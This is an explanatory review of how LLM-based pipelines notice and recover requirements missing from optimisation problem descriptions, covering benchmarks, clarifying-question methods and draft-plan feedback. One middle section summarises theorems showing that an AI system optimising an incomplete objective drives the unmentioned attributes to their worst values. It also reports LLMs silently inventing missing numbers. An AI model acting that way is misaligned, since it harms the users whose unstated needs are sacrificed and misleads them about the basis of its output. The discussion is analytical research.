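A careful reader would be suspicious of the repeated digits. But the invented costs are in a plausible range, the solver accepts them, and someone who sees only the final plan has no reason to look at them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that an assumption made early in a conversation affects every later turn and may become visible only in the final answer, if at all.

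Zhang and colleagues wanted complete problems for training and testing, so any consistent numbers would do. They had an LLM compare the code with the text and write the new numbers into the problem, then inspected the results by hand. But a plan based on 39 invented costs would be of little use to a real airline, which has its own costs.

The repair procedure also suggests a way to detect guesses. If a number appears in the code but not in the description, the LLM probably supplied it.

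### How SAILOR finds and replaces guessed numbers

Sadeghi and colleagues built SAILOR around this comparison. Suppose the workshop owner had written that she had limited hours and wood for only a few table tops, without giving either figure. An LLM might fill in 40 hours and 8 table tops.

1. The LLM writes the code and lists the numbers it had to guess.
2. A program extracts every number from the code and labels it "known" if it appears in the description and "guessed" if it doesn't. The program recognises 40 and 40.0 as the same number, but it doesn't match 40 with "forty".
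3. For each guess, SAILOR assumes that the true value lies between a hundredth of the guess and a hundred times the guess. It tries different values in that range and solves again to see how much the result depends on them.
4. SAILOR asks the user about one guess, puts the answer into the code, solves again and chooses the next question. It can ask up to 30.

A question may request the exact value, ask whether the value lies above some threshold, or ask the user to confirm an estimate. SAILOR chooses the question with the highest score:

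```
score = expected drop in uncertainty × (0.5 + 0.5 × influence)
```

Influence runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how far the optimal value moves when the guess changes. In the workshop, the hours could range from 0.4 to 4,000, which would move the profit between zero and 60,000 euros. The number of table tops could range from 0.08 to 800, but the profit would stay the same because the best plan contains no tables. If the two guesses were equally uncertain, SAILOR would ask about the hours first.

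To test the system, the researchers took problems from seven benchmarks and replaced the most influential numbers with phrases such as "a certain rate". GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the formulations, and a *simulated user*, a program that held the hidden numbers, answered the questions. The table shows how often the final result was within 0.01% of the benchmark's value across the 1,723 problems.

| Benchmark | Guesses kept | Values revealed | Questions per problem |
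|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

Keeping the guesses gave the benchmark's value in only 5.6% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is strong evidence against silently guessing important numbers, but it doesn't measure how often guesses fail for ordinary omissions, because the researchers deliberately hid numbers that affected the result and chose them with much the same measures that SAILOR uses to rank its questions. On the other hand, some matches may come from wrong guesses, since different numbers can lead to the same optimal value.

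The improvement after questioning is also probably larger than real users would produce. The simulated user always revealed the exact value, even when SAILOR asked only whether it was above a threshold. Real users may give rough figures, confuse units or decline to answer. Part of the improvement came from the LLM revising its remaining guesses after each answer. Without these revisions, the average over the seven benchmarks was 64.2% instead of 66.4%.

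Ranking the questions by influence made no clear difference. The average was 66.1% without ranking, and the researchers turned it off by default in their released software. The result isn't surprising, because the simulated user would answer up to 30 questions and SAILOR rarely needed more than a few. The order might matter more if a busy owner answered only one question.

SAILOR can change numbers in the code, but it can't repair a formulation with the wrong structure. Even with complete descriptions, the result matched the benchmark for only 46.0% of ComplexLP problems. Using the weaker GPT-4o-mini to write the formulations reduced the share of correct results on NL4LP from 87.6% to 44.4%, a far larger drop than any change to the questioning caused.

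SAILOR would miss the order for five tables because the code contains no number for it. If an LLM wrote T ≥ 0, the zero would count as a guess, but SAILOR would still have no range of values to try, because its range runs from a hundredth of the guess to a hundred times the guess, and both are zero. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges don't suit guesses of zero.

### What a solver gives up

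When an LLM writes a travel itinerary, it may meet an unstated requirement because most itineraries do. A solver doesn't follow what is typical, so it picks the plan that does best on the stated objective, even if the gain is tiny and the plan gives up something the user forgot to mention.

A workshop owner might have made both tables and chairs out of habit, and so met the order. The solver puts all 40 hours into chairs because they earn more per hour, and it would do the same if the difference were only one cent. A solver is therefore especially likely to break an omitted requirement when meeting it would worsen the objective value.

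Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved two theorems about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine optimises an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the objective always rises with the attributes it includes. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value.

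Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher. The workshop resembles this case because tables are at their minimum of zero, although the model assumes that quantities vary continuously. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such a state isn't necessarily bad for the person.

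The second theorem gives the conditions under which it must become bad. Let U(s) be the value of state s to the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the resources allow it. The condition is that for every number u, the set

```
{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }
```

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if one moves far enough in any direction, the state becomes either impossible or worth less than u. When this condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually bring the person's value down to u or lower, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse is also true, so without the condition there is no such guarantee.

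For example, suppose a factory divides 10 units of resources between output, x, and upkeep, y. Upkeep can be negative, because the factory can postpone repairs and use the resources for production. The owner's value is

```
U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y)
```

so a lack of either becomes more and more harmful. The objective mentions only output.

| | Upkeep | Output | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
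| Upkeep cannot fall below 0 | 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| Upkeep cannot fall below −5 | −5 | 15 | −32.00 |
| Upkeep cannot fall below −10 | −10 | 20 | −1,024.00 |

The lower upkeep can go, the worse the outcome for the owner, even though output keeps rising. If her value were x + y, the compactness condition would fail. She would gain a unit of output for each unit of upkeep lost, and the total would stay at 10.

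The theorem doesn't imply that every omission is disastrous. The number of tables can't fall below zero, so the workshop owner risks losing one customer's order and perhaps the customer. The danger is greater when the omitted attribute can get much worse, as with postponed repairs or staff exhaustion.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. In the first, the person revises the objective at regular intervals, which can help under further assumptions. In the second, the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute at its current level. Any improvement in the objective then benefits the person, provided the objective values the mentioned attributes as the person does. The researchers acknowledge that this is difficult when nobody has a full list of the attributes. In the workshop, though, a pipeline that had last week's plan could keep the number of tables the same.

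### Requirements recovered from records

Records can supply what the description lacks because the people who made them knew the business. An order book might contain the requirement directly, with the customer, quantity and delivery date. Past plans are less direct, since they show what the owner did but not why.

*TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recover missing requirements from plans that users have corrected. Each past case contains the data, the plan the formulation produced and the plan the user chose instead. In the paper's introductory example, a manufacturer makes motors and machines, but the formulation omits the requirement that each machine have a motor. The solver recommends three machines and no motors, and the user changes this to two of each. The correction shows that something is wrong, but several rules would explain it.

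The same problem arises if the workshop owner changes the plan from 20 chairs to 5 tables and 10 chairs. At least three rules would make her new plan optimal with 40 hours of work, but they lead to different plans with 60 hours.

| Possible rule | Best plan with 40 hours | Best plan with 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 tables | 5 tables, 10 chairs | 5 tables, 20 chairs |
| At most 10 chairs | 5 tables, 10 chairs | 10 tables, 10 chairs |
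| At least one table for every two chairs | 5 tables, 10 chairs | 8 tables, 14 chairs |

A second correction, made in a week with 60 hours, would help tell these rules apart. An LLM would probably guess from general knowledge that machines need motors, but it has less reason to prefer one of the three workshop rules over another.

TACIT combines both kinds of evidence. In one approach, an optimisation program looks for a mathematical rule that every corrected plan satisfies and some of the formulation's plans break. An LLM then makes the rule more natural. It might round a coefficient of 0.98 to 1 or extend a rule about one depot to all depots. In the other approach, the LLM proposes a type of rule with the numbers left blank, and the optimisation program works out the numbers from past cases. TACIT keeps a change if it helps explain more of the corrections, meaning that the user's plan becomes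 optimal or nearly so and the rejected plan does worse.

The researchers tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations, with 128 past cases for each. They counted a formulation as recovered if its plans were feasible and within 1% of the best value in all 256 new cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the LLM, TACIT succeeded in 64.2% of attempts, compared with 46.8% when the LLM worked from the corrections alone. It recovered 78.9% of the formulations in at least one of five attempts, but a firm that didn't know the right formulation might struggle to tell which attempt had succeeded.

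These results show that corrected plans can contain enough information to recover missing requirements. But the corrections came from formulations the researchers had written, not from human planners, and every corrected plan in the main test was optimal. When the researchers allowed corrections up to 5% worse than optimal, the recovery rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. A workshop that planned once a week would need almost two and a half years to collect 128 cases, although Bouscary and colleagues report that TACIT still performed well with fewer.

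Solved problems can also show what kinds of detail users should provide. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines* describes a method, AGOPS, that uses them to write a checklist for a particular task. The checklist for programming tasks, for example, tells users to specify whether the order of items matters. When a simulated user wrote prompts with this checklist, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on one set of incomplete programming problems rose from 49.7% to 87.6%. But the simulated user could see the reference answers, and the researchers didn't test the checklists with real people. A checklist for workshops might well mention standing orders, but the number five would still have to come from the owner or her order book.

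Even when a record contains the missing fact, an LLM may not use it. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, an AI agent that had been failing to look up a necessary fact looked it up in all ten trials when the researchers demanded the lookup, but in only one of ten when they merely mentioned it. Even after looking the fact up, the model did not always use it. A developer who connects a pipeline to the order book therefore needs to check that order quantities reach the formulation.

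Past practice may also differ from what the owner wants now. TACIT assumes that the same unknown formulation lies behind all the corrections, but customers leave, machines break down and prices change. Suppose a chair earned only 20 euros last year, or 10 euros per hour. Tables, at 12.50 euros per hour, would then have been more profitable, and the best plan with 40 hours would have been ten tables. Software given last year's plans without the prices might conclude that the workshop must always make at least ten tables, when the owner chose ten only because tables earned more.

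A written order can be out of date too. If the customer cancelled by phone and nobody updated the order book, the pipeline would add T ≥ 5 and the owner would spend 20 hours on tables the customer no longer wanted. But the entry is still a reason for the pipeline to ask her whether the customer wants five tables this week.

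## Clarifying questions before the model is built

The workshop owner knows about the five tables, so a pipeline could ask her before it writes any mathematics. To do this well, an LLM has to notice that something is missing, choose a question that would reveal it, and keep asking until it has enough information. Tests of these abilities show that an LLM can be good at one and poor at another.

### Noticing a gap and choosing a question

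*QuestBench*, the set of puzzles with one fact removed, mainly tests whether an LLM can choose the right question to ask. The LLM sees a puzzle and a list of questions, and has to pick one whose answer would make the puzzle solvable. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The best ones picked a right question for more than 90% of the school mathematics problems, but for only 49.9% of the logic puzzles and 47.3% of the planning puzzles, which involve stacking blocks. A simple search program found a right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles, so those puzzles contained the information needed to choose one.

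The models had trouble choosing which question to ask even on logic puzzles they could solve when given the missing fact. When Li and colleagues counted only those puzzles, each model's accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point.

The models were also poor at noticing that a puzzle was incomplete. The researchers mixed complete and incomplete puzzles and let the models answer "not sure". About 42% of the planning puzzles were incomplete, but three of the strongest models gave that answer for between 0.7% and 4.6% of them. The models' ability to notice that information was missing was only weakly related to their ability to identify what was missing, with rank correlations of 0.09 for logic and 0.11 for planning (1 would be a perfect match).

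Newer models now do well on the easy puzzles. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends *QuestBench* to puzzles with up to four missing facts and tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its first school mathematics problems were so easy that the researchers had to write harder ones. On the logic puzzles, the models detected that information was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high, and telling them the right number helped only a little.

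A poor first question did little harm, because models that kept looking for information got enough of it almost as often as models that asked a good first question. In medical cases, however, one finding determines which test matters next, and asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually learned everything it needed.

An LLM may also notice a gap without asking about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that LLMs recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. Its count of clarifying questions was generous, since it included responses that asked for clarification but also gave an answer.

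Most of these puzzles come with a list of everything one could ask about, including the missing facts. The workshop message has no such list, and nobody can give the pipeline one for a real workshop.

### The facts withheld in OR-Clarify

OR-Clarify, a benchmark of incomplete optimisation problems by Ge and colleagues, is the test closest to the workshop's situation. For each problem, a program hid about half of the eligible rules, objectives and assumptions, chosen at random, and left all the numbers in the text. It made this selection only once per problem so that every system faces the same gaps.

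Only after this step did the researchers grade the 178 withheld facts by severity.

| Severity | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can change the problem itself | 75 | Whether a route returns to its start |
| Can make the formulation incomplete or materially wrong | 83 | Whether unmet demand carries a penalty |
| Secondary detail | 20 | Whether a vehicle's schedule may run into the next day |

They call the facts in the first two rows *core* facts, and 94 of the 100 cases have at least one.

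The simulated user, an LLM, answers only the question it is asked. The system under test has up to 20 turns and ends the conversation by declaring that it is ready to build the model. A second LLM then reads the transcript and decides which facts the system recovered. A fact counts only if the system identified it before declaring itself ready, either by asking about it or by checking an assumption ("Does every route end at the depot?"). Partial matches, vague catch-all questions and facts that the user reveals unasked earn no credit.

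No model did well when simply told to ask what it needed. The main score is the share of runs in which the system recovered every core fact. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 58.3% in both free dialogue and the multiple-choice format. GPT-5.5 reached 44.9% with multiple-choice questions. The score gives no credit for finding only some of the facts, but the average case has fewer than two withheld facts, so this strictness explains only part of the failures.

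### ORPilot's interview and InterOPT's list of gaps

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) interviews the user before building a model, as a human consultant would. Xie argues that models built too early are "technically correct but practically wrong". The interview agent is an LLM instructed to look for gaps and ask at most one question per turn. It may finish only when the objective, decisions, constraints and data requirements are clear. It updates a structured summary of the problem after each answer, and before finishing it shows the user a summary to correct.

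In one of Xie's tests, involving a supply chain with 50 factories and 500 customers, the agent assumed that storage limits, costs and revenues varied from month to month, and that the factories and warehouses started with stock. The user corrected both assumptions after seeing the summary. But the test problem came with a full mathematical model, so the user presumably knew exactly what the summary should contain.

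InterOPT, the method that Ge and colleagues propose, keeps a list of gaps instead. Each turn has four steps.

1. An LLM reads the description and the conversation so far and adds up to three gaps to the list. It looks for six kinds: objectives, the scope of the decisions, operating rules, time boundaries, relationships between things or decisions, and whether a rule is strict.
2. The LLM decides whether to ask or to stop. If it asks, it writes three candidate questions, each tied to an open gap on the list.
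3. A selector chooses one of the three. It gives priority to questions that could change the objective, followed by those about constraints and rules.
4. The user answers, and the system marks the gap as "asked".

A gap leaves the list of open gaps once the LLM has asked about it, even if the answer was useless. The LLM may also stop asking while gaps are still on the list. Even an empty list is weak evidence that no gaps remain, because the LLM may have overlooked some.

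Ge and colleagues ran InterOPT and several other methods with the same LLM, DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the comparison, they adapted ORPilot's interview and GATE, an earlier method for finding out what people prefer. The table also lists the number of silent assumptions, which are withheld facts that a system treated as settled without asking.

| | All core facts recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
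|---|---|---|---|
| **Free dialogue** | | | |
| Plain instructions | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| With a reviewer who can refuse a stop | 49.4% | 0.42 | 5.6 |
| InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| GATE | 56.0% | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| ORPilot's interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| **Multiple choice** | | | |
| Three options | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Three options and free text | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| With a reviewer who can refuse a stop | 51.7% | 0.61 | 2.9 |
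| InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

In free dialogue, ORPilot's interview beat InterOPT with almost the same number of questions and about half as many silent assumptions. On this benchmark, it also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 58.3%, which the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 had reached with plain instructions.

InterOPT did much better than the baseline with multiple-choice questions, but it asked about four times as many. Ge and colleagues also compared the methods after equal numbers of questions and found that InterOPT's lead came largely from later questions, when the other multiple-choice methods had almost stopped finding anything new.

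Asking more questions is not enough by itself. One version of InterOPT for free dialogue kept the list but removed the step that compares candidate questions. It asked 9.5 questions per run and recovered all core facts in 50.6% of runs, a smaller share than the full method, which asked 4.8 questions per run. The extra questions had some benefit, since this version made far fewer silent assumptions (0.25 per run).

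The free-text option matters because the LLM that writes the answer choices can be wrong about what is possible. In 132 of 1,129 multiple-choice exchanges, none of the three choices matched the user's situation, and the user typed a correction. Without the free-text option, a user has to choose the nearest wrong answer. For example, if a workshop owner had to say whether wood, storage or demand for chairs limits her, and none of them did, her answer would add a false constraint to the formulation, and the constraint would appear to come from her.

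### Stopping too early

InterOPT signaled that it was ready in 98.8% of its free-dialogue runs, but the judge found that it had stopped too early in 203 of the 500 runs, or 40.6%. Ge and colleagues consider stopping too early the main failure in free dialogue, since the system's questions were clear.

The same problem occurs in programming. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which tests LLMs on ambiguous requests, reports that nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the task required. Longer reasoning improved their code but did not make them ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did ask more, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

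A developer can force an LLM to keep asking questions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of systems that turn requests into database queries, required 2, 4, 6 or 10 questions before an answer, which recovered much of the lost performance. When the system had to ask two questions, most addressed real ambiguities, but further questions were less useful, and the researchers judged the approach inefficient. The reviewer in the OR-Clarify comparison had a smaller effect. In free dialogue, it added more than two questions per run but raised recovery by only about two percentage points.

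Better judgement about when to stop asking questions should still help with visible gaps. It can't identify an owner who has a requirement that nothing has signalled, because both workshop owners may give the same answers about their hours. The system can help the owner with the order only by asking both owners another question.

### Three questions for the workshop owner

Suppose the system asks, "Is overtime allowed?" The question addresses a visible gap in the message, which gives 40 hours without saying whether the limit is strict. The owner remembers her assistant's 8 hours on Saturday, which raise the best plan to 24 chairs and 720 euros. Her answer improves the formulation, but the plan still contains no tables.

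Next the system asks, "Are any orders already promised?" The question reminds her of the customer, and she mentions the five tables. They take 20 of the 48 hours and earn 250 euros. That leaves time for 14 chairs, which earn 420 euros. The plan is now 5 tables and 14 chairs, for 670 euros.

The system could ask about orders using only the general fact that workshops take them, with no hint that this one had an order for five tables. The question is broad enough to cover any product and quantity, but specific enough to remind the owner of an order. It still wouldn't uncover an owner's need to keep a bench free for repairs.

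The question "Is there anything else I should know?" covers every category, including the bench, but it gives the owner no cue. She left the order out because it was too routine to come to mind, so she could easily answer no again.

A made-up example shows why a system might ask both category questions and a catch-all question. Suppose 100 owners have each forgotten one requirement. For 70 of them, it falls into one of four categories that the developer thought of, such as orders or shortages of wood. The other 30 have forgotten something no developer would list. If a question about the right category reminds 90% of the owners it concerns, the four category questions recover 63 requirements. If a catch-all question reminds only a quarter of the owners, it recovers 25 alone. Asked after the other four, it recovers about 9 of the remaining 37, for a total of about 72. The catch-all question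 is therefore worth adding, even though it is the weakest of the five.

### What OR-Clarify's scoring rule misses

OR-Clarify would give no credit for those last 9 requirements. Its rule against catch-all questions is reasonable, though, because the simulated user has all the withheld facts. If it fully answered "Is there anything else?", a system could get a perfect score by asking only that, without understanding the problem. With the rule, the score depends on whether a system can work out for itself what is missing.

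It makes no difference to the workshop owner whether she or the system thought of the order. If she mentions the five tables while answering the question about overtime, the formulation can include them, but the judge would still mark the fact as not recovered. This scoring rule probably has little effect on the published scores, since the simulated user seldom revealed more than one fact at a time. It matters more for developers who use the benchmark to improve a system, because they have no incentive to keep a catch-all question that might help real users.

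The question about promised orders is harder to score. It identifies the kind of requirement but not the product or the quantity, so a judge might call it a recovery or only a partial match. Each fact in OR-Clarify comes with examples of acceptable questions, and the result would depend on how broad those examples were.

The way Ge and colleagues build their cases limits the benchmark more than the scoring does. Their procedure keeps all numbers in the text. If they applied it to a full record of the workshop's problem, the text would still mention five tables, and only the rule attached to that number could disappear. A reader would see the number and ask what it was for, so the missing order would be noticeable. InterOPT's 67.5% is therefore evidence about gaps that a careful modeller could notice, and we should not expect the same rate for requirements that leave no trace in the message.

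### Simulated users and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from programs that play the user. Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 version of GPT-4 in an early example from optimisation, *Can An LLM Elicit Information From Users In Simple Optimization Modelling Dialogues?* One LLM played a modeller who knew nothing about the problem, and another played a business owner who had the full text of an NL4Opt problem. For comparison, the researchers also had an LLM write both sides of the conversation with the problem text in view.

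Five computer science students rated 50 of these dialogues, two for each of 25 problems. On average, they gave the uninformed modeller 4.39 out of 5 for success and the informed one 4.65. This suggests that even an old model could conduct a sensible interview about a simple problem. But agreement between the students was low, and often close to chance for ratings of single turns. They also judged only the conversation, since the researchers did not build or solve a formulation from it. The modeller's mistakes included repeating the same kind of irrelevant question after several negative answers and never establishing what the owner wanted to decide.

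Whenever the modeller wrote a summary, another component compared it with the full problem text and reported any mistakes to the simulated owner, which is help no real owner gets. In one sample dialogue, the modeller asks a maker of mugs whether any other restrictions apply, and she says no. Her answer is correct because the text contains no others, but a real owner who had forgotten an order would also have said no.

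A real owner may also not know the answer. If asked whether the customer would accept the tables a week late, she might have to guess. She may misremember and say four tables instead of five. She may lose patience, and by the eighth of InterOPT's ten questions she might just choose the first option. Sadeghi and colleagues explicitly assume that users can supply a missing value when SAILOR asks a concrete question about it, and the simulated user in OR-Clarify always has the right fact.

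Researchers can make simulated users more difficult. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), on software requirements, includes one who nitpicks, one who changes their mind and one who answers vaguely. The vague user revealed little in each round of questions, and the models tended to continue for more rounds. With the user who changed their mind, new requirements often emerged late. Such experiments show how a system handles a given kind of behaviour, but not how common it is among real users, because researchers decide in advance how often the simulated user forgets or gives up.

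Studies with real people are rarer. In *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), people planned trips by telling an LLM what they liked. The LLM suggested sights and scored them to match these preferences, and a solver chose the route. Participants managed to set up their own optimisation problems, and their routes kept to the time limits better than those they made with the comparison tools. This is encouraging, but the system took the kinds of constraint as known in advance and had users enter the limits themselves, so nobody had to discover a forgotten rule.

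Clarifying questions can also change how people treat the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM assistants that asked clarifying questions with assistants that didn't, in an experiment with 180 participants. The participants faced six everyday decisions, and some of the assistants' answers broke a constraint stated in the participant's request. Participants who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the answer and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it was wrong. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if the error concerned something the assistant had asked about.

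A workshop owner may check a production plan more carefully than an everyday decision. But if the effect carries over, asking her about overtime may make her less likely to notice that the new plan contains no tables. She has explained about her assistant and the Saturday shift, and the new plan uses all 48 hours, so she has more reason to trust it than she had to trust the first one.

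## Showing the user a draft model or plan

A pipeline can also solve the problem first and show the workshop owner the result for feedback. If she reads "20 chairs, no tables", she will probably object at once, because a customer is waiting for five tables. The developer doesn't have to think of asking about orders. An owner who has promised a shop no more than a dozen chairs would object to the same draft for a different reason.

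The owner can compare the plan with what she knows about her business, which the solver-based checks can't do, so her reaction can contain information that the text lacked. In the earlier example, 100 owners send the same message and five of them have orders for tables, but a check that uses only the text can't identify those five. If the owners read the plan and four of the five notice that the tables are missing, those four get a better plan, and the 95 without orders keep the plan that suits them.

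### Ten schools and 436 simulated users

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) measured how much such reactions can improve a plan, using a simplified version of a real problem from San Francisco's public schools. Ten schools with 5,857 students must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. The district wants to limit the largest number of students starting at the same time, because a higher peak requires more buses. It also wants to keep the average change from current start times small.

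In the experiment, GPT-4.1 played users who were parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each user had a table that gave a schedule points for the start time of the user's own school, for a peak below a certain number of students, and for an average change below a certain number of minutes. The simulated users had to talk like ordinary people without revealing the points. Combining 109 such tables with two styles of speech (vague and precise) and two kinds of feedback gave 436 users.

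Whenever the assistant proposed a schedule, the simulated user ran a tool that scored it. For half of the users, the tool reported only whether the schedule had the highest possible score. For the others, it also reported which wishes the schedule met. The conversation ended when the user reached the highest score or saw no point in continuing, or after 20 turns. The researchers divided the points earned in each conversation by the highest possible score and counted a result of 1 as a success.

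| | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule, unchanged | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| One message that should include every wish | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

In the third row, the simulated users knew they would get only one reply and had to state all their wishes at the start. This helped much less than conversation, and Drossman and colleagues conclude that users discover what matters to them by seeing schedules.

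In one conversation, a simulated parent at the Ortega preschool asks only for an earlier start. The assistant moves Ortega from 9:30 to 7:50, which raises the average change across the district from 8.5 to 19.5 minutes. The parent objects to the disruption at other schools only after this move, and later objects to the number of students arriving at once. The parent finally accepts a schedule in which Ortega starts at 9:30 again, but the peak number of arrivals is 2,453 students instead of 2,565.

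The simulated parent hadn't forgotten anything, though, because the table of points was in its instructions from the beginning. The scoring tool also flagged every schedule that fell short, whereas the workshop owner has to notice the missing tables herself. Vague users succeeded 69.7% of the time when the tool reported which wishes the schedule met, but 44.0% of the time when it reported only whether they had reached the top score. Conversation also allowed several attempts, and the researchers counted the best schedule found at any point. The experiment is good evidence that reactions to a plan convey things the first message didn't, but it doesn't show how often a person who has forgotten a requirement will remember it on seeing a plan.

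The assistant in these conversations could change the model only through four prepared tools, which let it fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight of an objective, cap the peak or average change, and remove a constraint. An assistant that knew nothing about the district in advance and wrote its own code, much like an ordinary chatbot, succeeded 31.4% of the time. With GPT-5, the chatbot-like version's success rate rose to 44.7%, while the rate for the version with tools stayed about level, at 63.3%.

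The four tools cover everything the simulated users cared about, but a real principal might remember that two schools share a bus and can't start at the same time. None of the tools could express that rule directly, and a user's reaction to a draft helps only if the system can turn it into a constraint.

### Real participants

People form new preferences when they see a proposal. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, built MeetMate, an assistant for scheduling meetings at work. It suggests a time, an LLM turns the organiser's reaction into a constraint, and a solver finds the next suggestion. The researchers first had people keep a diary of their scheduling preferences, then watched participants use the system. They report that preferences took shape as people evaluated the suggestions. For instance, someone might not realise that they want a 15-minute break until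 they see more than two hours of meetings in a row.

A wish for a break can arise on the spot, whereas the owner already had the order for five tables and failed to mention it. Seeing a plan could plausibly help with both, since recognising a mistake is easier than listing every requirement from memory. But Lawless and colleagues used MeetMate to observe how preferences develop, so their study doesn't give a detection rate for forgotten requirements. No published study appears to have given real people a requirement, left it out of the description of an optimisation problem, and counted how many noticed the omission when they saw the plan.

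### What to put on the screen

A draft can take several forms, and some are much more likely than others to remind the owner of her order.

| Display | What the workshop owner would read |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the model | Earn as much as possible from tables and chairs in 40 hours. |
| List of assumptions | Whole pieces only. No minimum number of tables or chairs. |
| One plan | 20 chairs and no tables, for €600. |
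| Two plans | 20 chairs for €600, or 5 tables and 10 chairs for €550. |

The paraphrase is the least likely to remind the owner of the order. It works like back-translation with a person as the judge, and she knows about the order, but the paraphrase only repeats what she wrote. The list of assumptions helps if it contains the right line. A program could produce that line from the lowest and highest values the formulation allows for each product, without guessing at her business. An LLM that lists only the assumptions it has identified might leave the line out.

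The web version of OptiMUS, built by AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, shows the user much more of the model. Each constraint appears as a sentence, a formula and a piece of code, and the user can correct all three. The LLM rates its confidence in each item from 1 to 5, and the app highlights anything below 5. A doctoral student checked 40 items and found one error, which was among the 12 items the app would have highlighted. The other 11 were correct. The app can't highlight a constraint that is missing from the model. The researchers switched off user feedback in their main experiments, so the accuracy figures don't show how much the corrections help.

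The slides *AI and the future of optimization modeling* (Udell, 2026), by one of the developers, demonstrate the app on a production problem. The app invents a rule that quantities must be whole numbers, which a careful reader can spot and delete. It also lists a constraint labelled "non-negative production", but the formula beside it requires each product to reach its minimum sales. A user who read only the label would approve the constraint. Reading the formula takes training that the workshop owner may not have, and AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues designed the system mainly for people who already work with optimisation.

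Users need no such training to read a plan. When the system has identified which requirement is in doubt, showing two plans is even better. The dispatcher whose request didn't mention the depot could settle the question by choosing between a 5 km route that ends at the last customer and an 8 km route that returns to the depot. Participants in the study by Lawless and colleagues also found that contrasting suggestions gave them a sense of control and helped them decide faster.

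For the workshop, the system has no reason to offer a plan with exactly five tables, but it could look for one that differs noticeably from the best plan and earns almost as much. One table and 18 chairs would take 40 hours and earn 590 euros, 10 less than the original plan. Seeing a table in one plan and none in the other might be enough to remind the owner. The system should check that the alternatives really differ. In the conversation with the Ortega parent, the assistant presented two options with different caps on the average change, but both contained the same schedule.

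### When the user asks why

*OptiChat* presents a system that describes a finished model in words and answers users' questions about it by running the solver again. An optimisation expert supplies the model's code. If the owner asked why the plan contained no tables, OptiChat could add a constraint requiring at least one, solve again, and report that her profit would fall from 600 to 590 euros.

This answer is correct for the formulation, but it could lead her to drop a sound objection. In one of the paper's examples, managers worry about the cost of building two recovery centres, which handle remanufacturing, and would prefer fewer. OptiChat shows that no feasible plan has fewer than two, and the paper presents this as a way to persuade the managers. But they might know of a spending limit that the model lacks, in which case the two-centre plan would be infeasible too. A safer system would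 answer the question and then ask whether the user has a requirement in mind.

The paper tests whether the answers are accurate, using 172 questions about 24 models. With o3, a reasoning model from 2025, the system answered 78.4% of the "why not" questions correctly. Twenty-nine graduate students and researchers with experience in optimisation wrote the questions and reference answers, so the test doesn't show whether business users would discover a missing constraint this way.

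### Inferring a rule from accepted and rejected plans

The user might reject a plan without explaining why. *Constraint acquisition*, a branch of constraint programming, includes methods for working out the user's rule from a series of accepted and rejected plans. A simple method starts with a list of rules that might apply. If the user accepts a plan, the program deletes every rule the plan breaks. If she rejects a plan, at least one of the listed rules it breaks must hold.

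Suppose the workshop has 48 hours, including the Saturday shift. The list contains the three rules that could explain the owner's corrected plan in the earlier example: at least 5 tables, at most 10 chairs, and at least one table for every two chairs.

| Plan shown | Rules it breaks | Verdict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 chairs, no tables | All three | No | At least one rule holds |
| 5 tables, 14 chairs | Both rules that limit chairs | Yes | Neither of those two holds |

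Only the minimum of five tables remains, so that rule must hold. The result depends on which plans the program shows. If it had shown 5 tables and 10 chairs, the owner would have accepted, but her answer would have ruled out none of the three rules, because that plan satisfies them all.

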